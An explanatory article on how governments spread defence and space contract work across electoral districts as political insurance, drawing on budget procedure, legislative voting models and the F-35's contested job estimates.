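# Spreading government contracts across districts as political insurance: the F-35, the space race and AI infrastructure

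## How a government programme is funded and what it means to spread the work

Political insurance is the practice of placing a public programme's work so that future legislators will find the programme hard to cut. A government could buy nearly all of a new fighter aircraft or moon rocket from factories in one or two places. If the government, or the company it hires, instead divides the work among hundreds of factories in many electoral districts, many legislators will have jobs at home to defend each time they vote on the programme's funding. Critics in the United States call this political engineering.

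Their usual example today is the F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions for the American Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Seven partner countries, including Britain and Australia, contribute to its development and production, according to *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The obvious civilian comparison is Apollo, the programme that President Kennedy proposed to Congress in 1961 and that landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. The space agency, NASA, bought most of Apollo's hardware from private firms. Artemis is NASA's current programme to send astronauts back to the Moon. Its large rocket, the Space Launch System, first flew in 2022 and takes its main engines and boosters from the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011.

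### Money for one year at a time

Under the US Constitution, the Treasury can pay out only money that Congress has appropriated by law. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) describes the two steps Congress usually follows. Congress first passes an authorization, a law that creates or continues a programme and defines what the agency in charge may do but provides no money. It then passes an appropriation, a separate law that lets the agency sign contracts and make payments for a stated purpose, usually within a stated period. The House wrote this separation into its rules in 1837, after policy disputes had delayed funding bills, and the Senate followed in 1850. Because only the chambers' own rules require the separation, Congress can ignore it, and an agency may lawfully spend an appropriation even if the authorization has expired.

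Long projects are vulnerable because appropriations run on an annual cycle, even though an authorization can be permanent. A fighter or rocket programme stops unless Congress votes to fund it again. Well over half of federal spending falls outside this cycle, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, because the law that set up the programme also supplies the money. Most of the large benefit programmes are funded this way and continue until Congress votes to stop them.

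Weapons programmes also need authorization every year, so the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers all review them. Davis (2014), in *Politics and Defense Capabilities*, points out that these four committees can shrink, restrict or defund a programme. Congress can also buy equipment the services did not request and forbid them to retire equipment they no longer want. Davis, a Marine Corps pilot, concludes from three case studies that local jobs drive most of these changes. Three cases can show that this happens, but they are too few to show how often.

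The yearly vote matters because the risk of cancellation compounds. If each year's risk is independent, an invented 20-year programme with a 5 per cent risk of cancellation each year has about a 36 per cent chance of reaching the end (0.95 to the power of 20). If the yearly risk falls to 2 per cent, that chance rises to about 67 per cent. Real votes are not independent, and Congress cuts a programme's budget far more often than it cancels the programme. Still, somebody planning a 20-year programme has good reason to pay for a small improvement in each year's odds.

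### From the agency down to the suppliers

Once the agency has its appropriation, it signs a contract with a firm, the prime contractor, which hires subcontractors for the work it does not do itself. Nicastro (2024), in *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, puts Defense Department contract spending inside the United States at $440.7 billion in fiscal 2023. Five companies (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) tend to receive about a third of the department's contract money directly.

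The main contractors pass much of the work on to other firms. In a fighter programme, one subcontractor may supply the engine and another the radar. These firms buy parts and circuits from smaller firms, which buy metal and magnets from others. Each layer of suppliers is called a tier. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, counts five to six tiers in the average defence supply chain, and GAO reports that the US defence department relies on more than 200,000 suppliers. The address on the main contract is therefore a poor guide to where people do the work.

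Whoever decides where lower-tier work goes is making a political choice, whether or not they treat it as one. Opalo's *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States* reproduces a passage in which the journalist James Fallows explains that a $10 million order placed in one district wins over one representative, while the same order split between two districts wins over two. Fallows adds that the contractors, the military's buyers and the politicians all understand this. Formal models of legislatures refine this calculation. The passage describes a motive but does not establish how much it influenced any particular order.

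### Spinney's two "power games"

*Defense Power Games* (Spinney, 1990) argues that political engineering and front-loading, both Pentagon slang, work together. Franklin Spinney, a former Air Force officer, was describing his colleagues at the Defense Department, where he was a staff analyst.

Front-loading means understating a programme's full cost at the start so that it wins approval. The Pentagon draws up its budget as a five-year plan, while Congress decides what to buy one year at a time. According to Spinney, planners assumed that future budgets would grow faster than past ones had, that spending on new weapons would outgrow the cost of running the forces, and that each weapon would get cheaper as production sped up. These assumptions made room for a great many new programmes in the first year of the plan. Then Congress voted less than the plan needed, costs rose, and the Pentagon bought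 each weapon more slowly, which raised the unit cost. Spinney cites the F-15 fighter as one example. The plan for 1983 to 1987 included 390 aircraft, with the unit cost falling by 26 per cent. Congress paid for 207, and the unit cost in 1987 was 4 per cent higher than in 1983.

By the time the real price comes out, subcontracts are in place across the country, and legislators who might have refused to fund the programme at that price now have voters working on it. Understating the price and spreading the work are more effective together, because legislators can cancel an underpriced programme with few suppliers once they learn the real price, and may never approve a widely distributed one if they know its price from the start. Technical complexity helps with both, since nobody can price a complicated weapon with confidence and building one takes more subcontractors.

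Spinney's essay is a polemic, and it explains the tactics more convincingly than it shows that they work. In July 1989, as some members of Congress were gathering votes to cancel the B-2 stealth bomber, its maker Northrop released previously classified figures showing jobs and profits at risk in 46 states and 383 of the 435 House districts. Spinney called this attempted blackmail, but his endnote records that the following summer the House refused to pay for any more B-2s and the Senate halved the request. He also reports that Navy Secretary John Lehman told a critic in 1982 that it was "too late" to stop a 600-ship fleet because the Navy had front-loaded the budget, but adds that events proved Lehman wrong.

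The practice may well be older than the slang. Shortly after the 2016 election, The Fiscal Times, drawing on the military historian Gordon Adams, traced it to General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who supposedly built support for the young Air Force by splitting aircraft contracts among plants all over the country. Adams compared it to spreading peanut butter. The article's dates don't fit, however. It has Arnold doing this after the Second World War as founder of the independent Air Force, but he retired in 1946, the service became independent in 1947, and the big aircraft orders of his career came during the war.

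### Would the work go there if no legislator were watching?

Political insurance is easy to confuse with pork-barrel spending, where the benefits are local and all taxpayers share the cost. Davis describes a Texas congressman who added a $2.6 million no-bid engineering contract to a $461 billion defence bill, for a company's branch in his own district. The aim there was the local spending itself, whereas backers who use local spending as political insurance do so to keep a programme going. A legislator whose district receives the money may not notice any difference.

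In vote trading, members bargain across separate items, as when one supports another's dam in return for support for a naval base. Political insurance does not require such a bargain, because each member has a stake in the same item and can vote for it out of self-interest.

Work is also spread out for reasons unrelated to votes on the programme. Governments have moved arms factories apart so that one air raid could not stop production. Engine parts come from towns that already have engine makers. Nicastro notes that federal rules reserve some contracts for small businesses, which brings in more firms whatever the programme's backers want.

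Most of these cases can be sorted by asking whether the contractor or agency would put the work there if no legislator were watching. It would if the aim were to protect production from bombing or to use suppliers located where the skills are. It would not, or at least not at that price, if the aim were political insurance. It also would not in cases of pork or traded favours, so distinguishing these from political insurance requires asking whether the placement was meant to protect a larger programme.

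*The Arsenal of Democracy*, an economics working paper, examines a similar question for American military contracts from 1940 to 1944. A state's industrial capacity in 1939, including its capacity to build aircraft, strongly predicted how much contract money it received. Its likely importance in the presidential election predicted little or nothing, even in the months before the vote of November 1944. This counts somewhat against applying Arnold's peanut butter comparison to the war years. The paper measured only presidential politics, so it does not rule out favours to the district of a powerful committee chairman. The country may also have had less patience for political favours during a world war than in peacetime.

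A supplier map with nearly every state coloured in doesn't show whether a contractor spread the work for political reasons, though people often cite such maps as evidence for modern programmes. A contractor who chose every supplier on price and skill could produce much the same map, because the F-35 alone has about 40,000 parts and the firms able to make them were never all in one place. Telling political from commercial motives would take other evidence, such as a cheaper bid that the contractor turned down or a plant that it opened far from any trained workforce shortly before a vote. The map also doesn't distinguish a state with thousands of jobs from one with a single small order.

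The maps are also incomplete. The main federal procurement database leaves out subcontracts. For fiscal 2020 to 2024 it listed 115 active F-35 contracts, 114 of them with the United States as country of origin, although Lockheed Martin had found Chinese magnets in some of the aircraft. According to GAO, a Pentagon project had by April 2025 gathered origin data on the first two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of the F-35's parts. Officials estimated that this covered less than a tenth of all the suppliers behind those parts. Outsiders therefore rely on lists from the contractors, who have an obvious interest in making them long. As Northrop's B-2 figures showed, a list is useful to a company under threat however it came about. Even a firm that picked its suppliers on price alone may be able to use the map as political insurance when it lobbies Congress ten years later.

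### Insurance by contract

Contract terms, like geography, can make a programme harder to cut. The Defense Department normally signs new contracts every year, but Congress can let it use multiyear procurement, a single contract covering two to five years of purchases. The Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025) gives the example of buying 20 aircraft at a rate of four a year. Under annual contracts, Congress can stop after two years, having bought eight aircraft. Under a multiyear contract, the department may by then have paid for all 20 engines to get a bulk price, and the contractor may have equipped its factory to build all 20 aircraft. Congress must still approve the money each year. If it does not, the department must renegotiate, suspend or end the contract, and ending it can bring a cancellation penalty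 that repays the contractor's investment.

Supporters of multiyear contracts usually argue that they save money. Many estimates put the savings between 5 and 10 per cent, though nobody can observe what the same weapons would have cost under annual contracts. The Congressional Research Service lists the loss of flexibility as a principal drawback. Later Congresses cannot cut spending as freely, and when they must cut, programmes without multiyear contracts may lose more.

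A multiyear contract protects a programme only in its middle years. The law requires a stable design, which generally means that the maker has already built and tested a few, so a new programme cannot have this protection when it is most in doubt. (Block buy contracting, a looser arrangement, drops that requirement but is less likely to include a cancellation penalty.) Congress must also approve a multiyear contract openly, in two separate laws if it is worth more than $500 million, and the contract lasts five years at most. Suppliers spread across districts, by contrast, can be in place from the first development contract, without any vote on their locations, and may still be there decades later. A cancellation penalty is paid with public money, whereas a factory closure hurts one town and can lose its legislator votes at the next election, if the voters there notice and care.

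## Why spreading production can win votes

The case for political insurance is that a programme is safer when more districts share its work. It depends on four claims. Legislators reward programmes that employ people in their districts. Taxpayers everywhere share the cost, so no district pays much for the work it gets. Suppliers make the jobs visible to voters and their representatives. And the legislators who approve a programme cannot stop a later legislature from cancelling it, so its backers have to give future members their own reason to keep it. All four claims are roughly true, but each is open to an objection, and they support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to.

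### Four premises and their weak points

Few people doubt that legislators like local jobs. *Greasing the Wheels* (Evans 2004), a study of how congressional leaders use local projects to win members' votes, draws on the political scientist John Ferejohn to explain why members want such projects. Projects give members a record to campaign on and deter strong challengers by making them look secure. They also earn enough goodwill at home that members can vote as they please on other issues.

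However, jobs may decide very few votes. Knight (2003), in *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, notes that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal attribute nearly all the variation in congressional votes since the 1970s to a single dimension, which appears to be ideology. According to an essay in the political magazine The American Prospect, voting data in *The Technology Pork Barrel*, a 1991 book by the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, show that small district benefits do not sway members on technology projects. The essay adds that party and ideology matter more than local benefits on very large projects, which attract press attention. Both points count against political insurance, which usually splits a very large programme into small pieces. Still, a programme needs to win over only the members who are close to undecided, and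 some districts have more to lose than others. Thorpe, in *The American Warfare State*, argues that places with few other industries depend more heavily on the defence money they receive.

If the 435 House districts paid equal taxes, each would pay about $230,000 towards every $100 million of spending. But legislators may notice the total as well as their own district's share. In 1998 the House voted 337 to 79 against an amendment to remove 1,653 local projects, worth $9.5 billion, from a transport bill. Knight found that members were more likely to defend the projects if their own districts got more of the money, and less likely if their constituents bore more of the tax. The tax effect was not statistically significant in several of his tests, so there is weaker evidence that members notice the taxes than that they notice the benefits. If the defence budget is fixed, there is another cost,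 because money for one aircraft comes out of the budget for another, which also has suppliers.

Voters and legislators may not notice a program's work when subcontractors do it. A machine shop that makes brackets for a fighter may also make them for airliners, and its workers may not know which aircraft a batch is for. A large manufacturer can fill a small order without hiring anybody. Legislators often learn of such jobs only from the main contractor, as with Northrop's B-2 figures, and may discount what it tells them.

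Congress can bind later legislatures to some extent. Multiyear contracts do so for up to five years. The American Prospect's essay describes another example, in which Congress let an independent commission choose which military bases to close and could overrule the commission only by rejecting its whole list. This kept members from rescuing bases one at a time, even though the bases provided many local jobs. A later Congress can repeal such a rule, so backers of a long programme still have to worry about future votes. They also have to worry that a future Congress will find a way round the local interests they have built up.

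### A vote among ten districts

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a district with some of the work is more likely to support the programme than one with none. Adding districts still may not win more votes, because the work is limited and each new district takes some from the others.

An invented legislature of ten districts is voting on a programme that costs $100 million. Each district pays $10 million in tax and gets $7 million of national benefit, such as better defence, wherever the work is done. The work is worth only 20 per cent of its contract value to the district that does it, because the workers and materials would mostly have found other uses. The total local benefit to share out is therefore $20 million. Each legislator votes yes if her district's benefits exceed its tax.

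| Districts sharing the work | Net result for each of them | Net result for each other district | Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$17m | −$3m | 1 |
| 6 | +$0.33m | −$3m | 6 |
| 7 | −$0.14m | −$3m | 0 |
| 10 | −$1m | none left out | 0 |

In every row the country as a whole loses $10 million, since it pays $100 million for $70 million of national benefit and $20 million of local benefit. But the bill still passes when six districts share the work. If k districts share it, each gains 7 + 20/k − 10 million dollars, which is positive only when k is below about 6.7. With seven districts, each has a net loss, so the bill loses all seven votes.

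If the national benefit rises to $7.8 million per district, local work has to make up a shortfall of only $2.2 million in each. Eight districts can now share the work and gain $0.3 million each. With nine, each gains only about $0.02 million, and with ten, each loses $0.2 million. A programme with a larger national benefit can therefore support a wider coalition, but each added district still reduces the others' gains. Small gains are also easily lost. In the original example with six districts, a 5 per cent cost overrun would wipe out the gain in every district.

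When all ten districts share equally, each receives a tenth of the country's gain or loss. A programme that is bad for the country is then bad for every district, and no legislator should vote for it. It can pass only if some districts pay without getting their share of the work, or if legislators misjudge what the work is worth. Suppose they think it is worth 40 per cent of its contract value when it is worth only 20 per cent. With the work spread over all ten districts, each legislator expects a gain of $1 million and votes yes, but the country loses $10 million. The argument that near-universal distribution rescues bad programmes therefore depends on legislators overvaluing local work or ignoring the tax bill.

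Money already spent can change the vote. Suppose half the $100 million has been spent and cannot be recovered. Finishing the programme now costs each district $5 million and still brings it $7 million of national benefit. Every district gains at least $2 million by finishing, even if it has none of the work, so all ten legislators vote yes. Some may also vote yes because stopping would seem to waste the first $50 million. That reasoning is mistaken, but it does not depend on where the work is either. If the national benefit has also halved, to $3.5 million per district, every figure is half what it was at the start, and the bill again passes with the work in six districts and fails with it in one or all ten.

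So the survival of a half-built programme is poor evidence that its suppliers saved it. It would be better evidence if finishing the programme was no longer worth the remaining cost. Front-loading makes it especially hard to tell whether a programme survived because of its suppliers or because it was worth finishing, since it gives the spending and the subcontracts time to build up together. Cohen and Noll argue that timing also affects local pressure, which is strongest once a project is running because cancelling it then destroys actual jobs rather than promised ones.

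### Why include more than a bare majority?

In the ten-district example, the winning group is a minimum winning coalition, the smallest group of legislators able to pass a bill. Researchers studying local spending kept finding nearly unanimous coalitions in Congress, although theorists in the 1970s expected minimum winning ones. Weingast (1979) tried to explain why the coalitions were so large in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*.

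In his model, each legislator has one project. It benefits only her own district, and its benefit b exceeds its cost c. All districts share the cost of whatever the legislature builds, and members cannot pay each other for votes. Nobody votes for a single project in another district, so members put together bundles of projects. Under ordinary majority rule, a bare majority builds only its own projects. Because the model has no parties, committees or seniority, every possible bare majority is equally likely.

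Suppose a legislature has nine members, each with a project that costs $10 million and is worth $12 million to her district. If a coalition of five builds only its own projects, the $50 million cost is shared equally by all nine districts, at about $5.6 million each. The five districts in the coalition gain about $6.4 million each, and the other four lose $5.6 million each. Before the coalition forms, each legislator has a five in nine chance of being in it, so her expected gain is about $1.1 million. If the legislature instead follows an inclusive rule and builds all nine projects, every district gains $2 million for certain. According to a 2016 summary of the paper on edegan.com, majority rule is generally worth a(b − c) to each member, where a is her chance of being in the coalition, b is the benefit of a project and c is its cost. The inclusive rule is worth b − c, so every member prefers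 it because a is less than one.

Before they know who will be in the majority, all nine members prefer to build every project. Once five members know that they are the majority, they will be tempted to drop the other four, because each of the five would then get $6.4 million instead of $2 million. The preference also reverses if the projects are worth less than they cost, because building all of them then increases the loss.

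Weingast's model fits a highway bill better than a fighter programme. In the model, each member who joins the coalition adds a project at full value, but each district added to a fighter programme takes work from the others. His point about uncertainty still applies. A contractor planning for the next 20 years cannot know which districts will hold the deciding votes in year 15, so it has reason to place work in more than half of them, even though each district's stake will be smaller.

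### Lighthouses and canals

American public works before the Civil War show both the appeal and the drawbacks of including everyone. In *Equilibrium Impotence*, Wallis and Weingast (2005) ask why the federal government spent only about $60 million on transport between 1790 and 1860, while state and local governments spent more than $450 million. The federal government usually ran a surplus in peacetime, so lack of money does not explain the difference.

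They argue that Congress could not assemble a majority for a large canal because a project like New York's Erie Canal would help a few districts a great deal, while all the others paid for it and got nothing. Members often get around this by trading votes, but the government could afford only one or two such canals at a time, which left them too little to trade. A region that felt permanently shut out by a narrow majority might also leave the Union, a risk modern legislators rarely think about.

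Small projects were easier to pass. About $41 million of the $60 million went on lighthouses, harbours, rivers and roads around the country, usually in bills with something for everyone. Most of the rest came from schemes that promised not to raise taxes, such as grants of public land. Only about $1.9 million, spent on stock in canal companies, came from general taxation for large projects. States could fund a canal by taxing landowners according to how much it raised the value of their land, so people far from the canal paid little and had no reason to object. Congress could not do this because the Constitution required it to divide direct taxes among the states by population.

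Presidents also blocked transport bills that Congress had passed. Madison vetoed one in 1817 and Jackson another in 1830, partly on constitutional grounds. Still, the spending pattern fits the theory well, though Wallis and Weingast conclude that the small projects never added up to a transport system linking the regions. A canal's route limits which districts it can pass through, but a modern contractor can divide the work on a single aircraft among hundreds of towns. The contractor can therefore spread spending across districts much as a lighthouse bill did, while still producing one large thing.

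### Paying one part in n

Once every district has its own project, how big will the projects be? Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981), in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, gave the standard answer, which is that they will be too big. Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials for "The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending"*, set out the model formally. A project of size x brings its district a benefit b(x). It has three kinds of cost: spending inside the district, c₁(x); spending outside it, c₂(x); and side effects such as higher local prices, c₃(x). Taxes pay for the first two, and each of the n districts pays an equal share. The legislator chooses the size that makes this sum as large as possible:

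b(x) + c₁(x) − (1/n)[c₁(x) + c₂(x)] − c₃(x)

A planner who cared about the whole country would subtract all three costs in full. The legislator, by contrast, counts only her district's share of the tax, so in a legislature of 100 districts an extension costing $1 million costs her voters $10,000. She also treats money spent in her district as a gain, although for the country it is a cost. Evans observes that real politicians can likewise present a project's cost as a benefit to the place where the money goes. This overvaluation let a bad programme pass in all ten districts of the earlier example.

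The model assumes that members let one another choose the size of their own projects. Knight contrasts it with a bargaining model in which one member proposes the whole budget, funds projects in just enough districts to pass it, and gives the others nothing. Both models predict waste, but in the bargaining model the districts left out get too little.

If each district's share of the tax shrinks as the number of districts, n, grows, larger legislatures should spend more. Economists call this the law of 1/n, but Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending*, combined the results of 30 studies and found no robust effect in either direction. Four of the studies compared places just above and just below a cutoff that changes the number of seats, which isolates cause better, and all four found that larger legislatures spent less. The paper's supplement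 also shows that a related model can predict more spending or less, depending on how much economic damage taxes do. These results don't refute the idea that legislators care more about local benefits than about shared costs, since adding seats may change a legislature in other ways. But the law of 1/n is better treated as a description of an incentive than as a forecast of government spending.

### When districts build something the whole country uses

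In the 1981 model, both the project and its benefits are local. A fighter jet defends the whole country, but only some districts get the factories. *Samuelson Meets Federalism* (Brueckner, Craig and Lee, 2019) models this case. It begins with a textbook cartoon in which an Air Force general boasts that nothing can attack his new weapon, because its components come from all 435 congressional districts.

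The model country has n identical districts, each with one legislator and a fixed number of workers. Workers make either private goods or fighters, and national defence is the total number of fighters made. Building fighters draws workers away from private firms, which raises local wages. Everyone pays the same tax and receives the same share of company profits, so districts differ only in wages. A majority coalition decides how many fighters to buy and how to divide the work, with one share for each member's district and another for each district outside the coalition.

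If a majority starts from equal shares and moves a little of the work from outsiders to its own members, the members' wages rise, while the total cost, and therefore everybody's tax, hardly changes at first. A majority can thus always do better than an equal split. It will also stay as small as possible, because each extra member would take work from the others. The model therefore predicts a minimum winning coalition, for much the same reason that a seventh district spoiled the bargain in the ten-district example.

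In the model, however, coalition members leave some work to other districts, because concentrating it in their own makes labour scarce there and each fighter more expensive, which raises taxes for members too. In a numerical example with 15 districts and a coalition of eight, each member's district gets 10.6 per cent of the work and each of the others gets 2.2 per cent, where an equal share would be 6.7 per cent. A supplier map of this imaginary country would show work in all 15 districts, although eight of them held about 85 per cent of it.

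The coalition also buys too many fighters. An extra fighter raises wages in a member's district by more than in the average district, but everyone pays the same tax for it. Fighters therefore look cheaper to members than they are, and in the example the coalition orders about 9 per cent too many. If every district had an equal share of the work, the extra tax needed to pay the higher wages would exactly offset each district's gain from them, and legislators would choose the right number. In this model, concentrating the work causes the inefficiency, and spreading it perfectly evenly would be best.

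That last result needs caution because it assumes that every district is equally good at making fighters and becomes less efficient the more it makes. Aircraft often cost less each as a factory makes more of them, and skilled engineers are unevenly distributed. Brueckner and colleagues discuss differences in skill only briefly. If large factories are cheaper per aircraft, an even split among 435 districts would be extremely wasteful. Their explanation of why a coalition buys too much is more useful because it assumes little more than that the work raises local incomes and that coalition members have more of it.

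The model also implies that the general in the cartoon has spread the work too widely. Under its assumptions, an agency that simply wanted the largest possible programme would give work to a bare majority of districts and nothing to the rest. The paper suggests that an agency might include more districts because excluded members may become uncooperative on other bills, or because legislators who fear exclusion may agree to include everybody. In its data on federal grants, spending is even more concentrated than the model predicts, perhaps because committee chairs have unusual power. Its statistical test does, however, link wider distribution to larger programmes.

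### Is spreading the work ever good policy?

Slow or unsteady funding can make a long project more expensive, as in Spinney's F-15 example. If a programme is worth finishing, anything that steadies its funding may save money, even if the suppliers cost a little more. Cohen described the same incentive in science, though not as advice. In *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine* (1991), she told Michaud that researchers with small projects do not last long, and that the way to get stability is to make a project so big that it becomes "a monster in its own right".

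Evans defends local favours more broadly, arguing that they help to pass national laws. Her opening example is the tax reform of 1985 and 1986, which aimed to close loopholes for businesses and the rich. Before his committee voted, chairman Dan Rostenkowski telephoned members to tell them about special tax breaks he had put in the bill for projects in their districts, including stadiums, parking garages and a convention centre. Members who planned to vote against the bill got nothing. The few new loopholes helped to pass a law that closed many old ones, and people who disliked the method applauded the law. Evans adds that a law affecting the whole nation need not be in the public interest, and the same is true of a fighter or a rocket.

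Political insurance protects funding for bad programmes as well as good ones. Cohen gives the example of the Clinch River reactor, a demonstration nuclear plant in Tennessee with subcontracts all over the country. Its backers in the 1960s expected fast-growing demand for electricity, scarce uranium and a booming nuclear industry. By 1975, she says, these expectations were clearly wrong, but the government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years. As its costs grew, officials cut smaller-scale research that might have been useful later.

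Defenders also say that dispersal gives a country spare factories in case one fails, and more firms able to compete for the next contract. Both advantages depend on having more than one firm that can make the same thing. If a contractor has the wing made in one state, the landing gear in another and the radar in a third, a fire or strike at any of the three sites can stop production, and there is still only one bidder for each part. Paying two factories to make the same landing gear would protect against a stoppage at either one, but it usually costs more, and a contractor that only wants the votes of two districts can get them by ordering a different part from each.

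## The F-35: suppliers in nearly every state and work for partner countries

Lockheed Martin assembles most F-35s in Fort Worth, Texas, and smaller lines at Cameri in Italy and Nagoya in Japan assemble the rest. Other firms do much of the work before final assembly. Northrop Grumman makes the middle of the fuselage and the British company BAE Systems makes the rear. Both were part of the industrial team when full development began in 2001, according to Lam and Cozzarin in the US Air Force's *Air & Space Power Journal*. Pratt & Whitney makes the only engine, since the US government dropped a rival in 2011.

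*Evaluating the Economic Impact of the F-35*, a white paper by the consultancy AeroDynamic Advisory that Lockheed Martin hosts on its website, divides the suppliers into four tiers. Tier 1 firms deliver large sections to Lockheed Martin, Tier 2 firms sell them sub-assemblies, Tier 3 firms machine the parts, and Tier 4 firms supply the raw material. Of the money left after gross profit, a typical Tier 1 firm spends 50 to 70 per cent on its own suppliers, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in Tier 2 and 20 to 30 per cent in Tier 3. The firms in the lowest tier help fill the map of suppliers but share a small part of the money. Even before subtracting profit, at most $70 of every $100 paid to a Tier 1 firm reaches Tier 2, $35 reaches Tier 3 and $10.50 reaches Tier 4.

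Much of the work at the top of the F-35 supply chain is in Fort Worth, which accounts for 59 per cent of the work on a 2026 parts contract worth about $1 billion, according to Mexico Business News' *Lockheed Martin Secures US$1 Billion Pentagon Deal for 198 F-35s*.

### From 125,000 jobs to 290,000

Lockheed Martin's estimate of the American jobs that depend on the F-35 has more than doubled in about a decade. In January 2014 the company claimed 125,000 jobs in 46 states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed exaggerates number of jobs on F-35 program, new report says*. A Lockheed Martin fact sheet (2020) gives more than 254,000 jobs in 48 states and Puerto Rico. The company's current web page, *Economic Impact*, gives more than 290,000 in 49 states and Puerto Rico.

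Some growth is plausible, since the company had built just over 100 F-35s by early 2014. It had built more than 990 by March 2024, when the Pentagon approved full-rate production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024).

The supplier numbers are harder to reconcile. The current web page gives 1,900 suppliers in one place and 1,650 in another. AeroDynamic's white paper gives more than 1,700 worldwide, while the 2020 fact sheet lists more than 1,900 "top-tier" suppliers, over 1,800 of them in the United States and Puerto Rico. A 2021 Lockheed Martin fact sheet repeats the figure of 48 states, although reporters who visited Fort Worth that year heard 45. The counts may cover different dates or different tiers, and the difference of three states could also come from three small orders.

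### What counts as an F-35 job

Direct jobs are in firms working on the programme. Indirect jobs are those estimated to exist because these firms and their workers spend money. Nobody can count indirect jobs directly, since a Fort Worth restaurant may not know that spending by F-35 workers supports one of its cooks' jobs. Analysts therefore estimate the direct jobs and apply a multiplier, so the total depends largely on which multiplier they choose.

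Lockheed Martin's 2014 figure consisted of 32,500 direct and 92,500 indirect jobs, or about 3.8 jobs in all for each direct one. William Hartung, a frequent critic of the Pentagon who worked at the Center for International Policy, a Washington non-profit, called this greatly exaggerated in *Promising the Sky* (2014). He used two earlier studies of defence employment to put the likely total at 50,000 to 60,000. According to a news summary that Palmer (2014) reposted on his blog, those studies found fewer than two indirect jobs per direct job, but that would allow a total of almost 97,500. Hartung's range makes sense if the studies found fewer than two jobs *in all* per direct job, because it implies a ratio of between 1.5 and 1.8.

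The company stood by its numbers. Its spokesman, Michael Rein, told the Los Angeles Times that its methods were "accepted by industry and leading economists" and that the impact would grow as production rose. His published reply did not explain the high ratio. The way the company classified jobs may explain it. The summary that Palmer reposted counts jobs at supplier firms as indirect, and suppliers do most of the work on an aircraft. If the studies Hartung used counted those jobs as direct, he was comparing figures based on different definitions, and the gap between the two estimates should be smaller than it looks.

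AeroDynamic's white paper counts supplier spending as direct and measures it in dollars. Lockheed Martin had estimated that the F-35 was worth $65 billion a year to the American economy, of which $30 billion was direct. AeroDynamic raised this to $72 billion, with $34 billion direct and $38 billion indirect. Lockheed Martin calls the estimate independent, but the consultants relied on the company's briefing on its method and its data on Tier 1 spending, and they accepted its multiplier. Their total was higher because they included more lower-tier suppliers and more maintenance. Military personnel do some of that maintenance on the flight line, and the forces would need mechanics for any other fighter too. The white paper also does not explain how it avoids counting a dollar twice when a Tier 1 firm receives it and passes it on to a Tier 2 firm.

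These estimates are all gross figures, which leave out the jobs that the same money would support if Congress spent it on a different aircraft or on schools, or left it with taxpayers. They therefore overstate what the economy would lose if the programme ended. They may still be a fair measure of the political loss, because machinists in Fort Worth would know that they had lost their jobs, while people who might have gained work elsewhere would not connect it to a vote on the F-35.

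### Where the jobs are

Hartung also objected that most of the 46 states had very little of the work. By Lockheed Martin's own estimates, Texas and California had more than half the jobs, and Florida, Connecticut and New Hampshire brought the total to 70 per cent. Eleven states, including Iowa, Louisiana and West Virginia, had fewer than a dozen jobs each. Those states elect 22 of the 100 senators, who therefore had almost no F-35 jobs to protect.

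In March 2025 Axios' *These states have the most F-35 fighter jet jobs* published newer figures from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems, including indirect jobs. Texas had 43,710, California 38,520 and Florida 37,790. If the 290,000 jobs on Lockheed Martin's web page were counted the same way, these three states have about 41 per cent of them, and Texas and California alone have only 28 per cent, down from more than half in 2014. The work may have spread out, or the companies may now be crediting more indirect jobs to other states. The Texas figure gives some reason for caution, because the head of the Machinists union claimed more than 55,000 jobs there in 2021.

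When Axios adjusts the ranking for population, New Hampshire moves to first, with about 319 jobs per 100,000 residents, followed by Utah with 181 and Florida with 167. New Hampshire has only around 4,500 of these jobs, but its senators have more reason to care about them than the raw total suggests.

House districts are a harder test, because political insurance depends on individual members. Divided evenly, the 290,000 jobs would come to about 670 in each of the 435 districts. The F-35 would account for roughly one American job in 550. Hartung wrote in HuffPost that in 2016 the company was claiming 2,623 direct and indirect jobs in Ohio, or about 160 for each of the state's 16 districts at the time. A member might well defend a plant with 160 workers, but many of these jobs were indirect and scattered among shops and restaurants whose owners had no reason to write to Congress about the F-35.

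Supplier maps also leave out air bases, which can give a state an interest in the F-35 even if it makes few parts. Alaska was among the eleven states with fewer than a dozen F-35 jobs, but Lockheed Martin's 2020 fact sheet shows F-35s at Eielson Air Force Base, near Fairbanks. An Alaskan senator may care much more about that base than about any parts order.

### Taking the jobs to Congress

By 2021 Adam Smith, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had called the F-35 a "rat hole" for public money, and the Air Force was considering whether to buy fewer than its planned 1,763. Breaking Defense's *Machinists Union Presses F-35 Jobs Campaign On Capitol Hill* describes how the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers responded. Its lobbyists met members of Congress, including House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and helped collect signatures for a letter of support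 from the bipartisan House F-35 Caucus. One of the caucus's two leaders was John Larson, whose Connecticut district includes Pratt & Whitney's headquarters.

The union was useful because it could reach Democrats who would not have listened to Lockheed Martin. Progressives wanted to cut the F-35 to pay for social programmes, but they also wanted well-paid union jobs and needed union support in the 2022 elections. The union pointed to Texas and Georgia, where Democrats hoped to gain or keep seats. Its political director, Hasan Solomon, told members of Congress that they could not claim to support veterans without supporting veterans' jobs at Lockheed Martin. He also argued that buying fewer aircraft would make each one more expensive, which could persuade even members with no suppliers in their districts.

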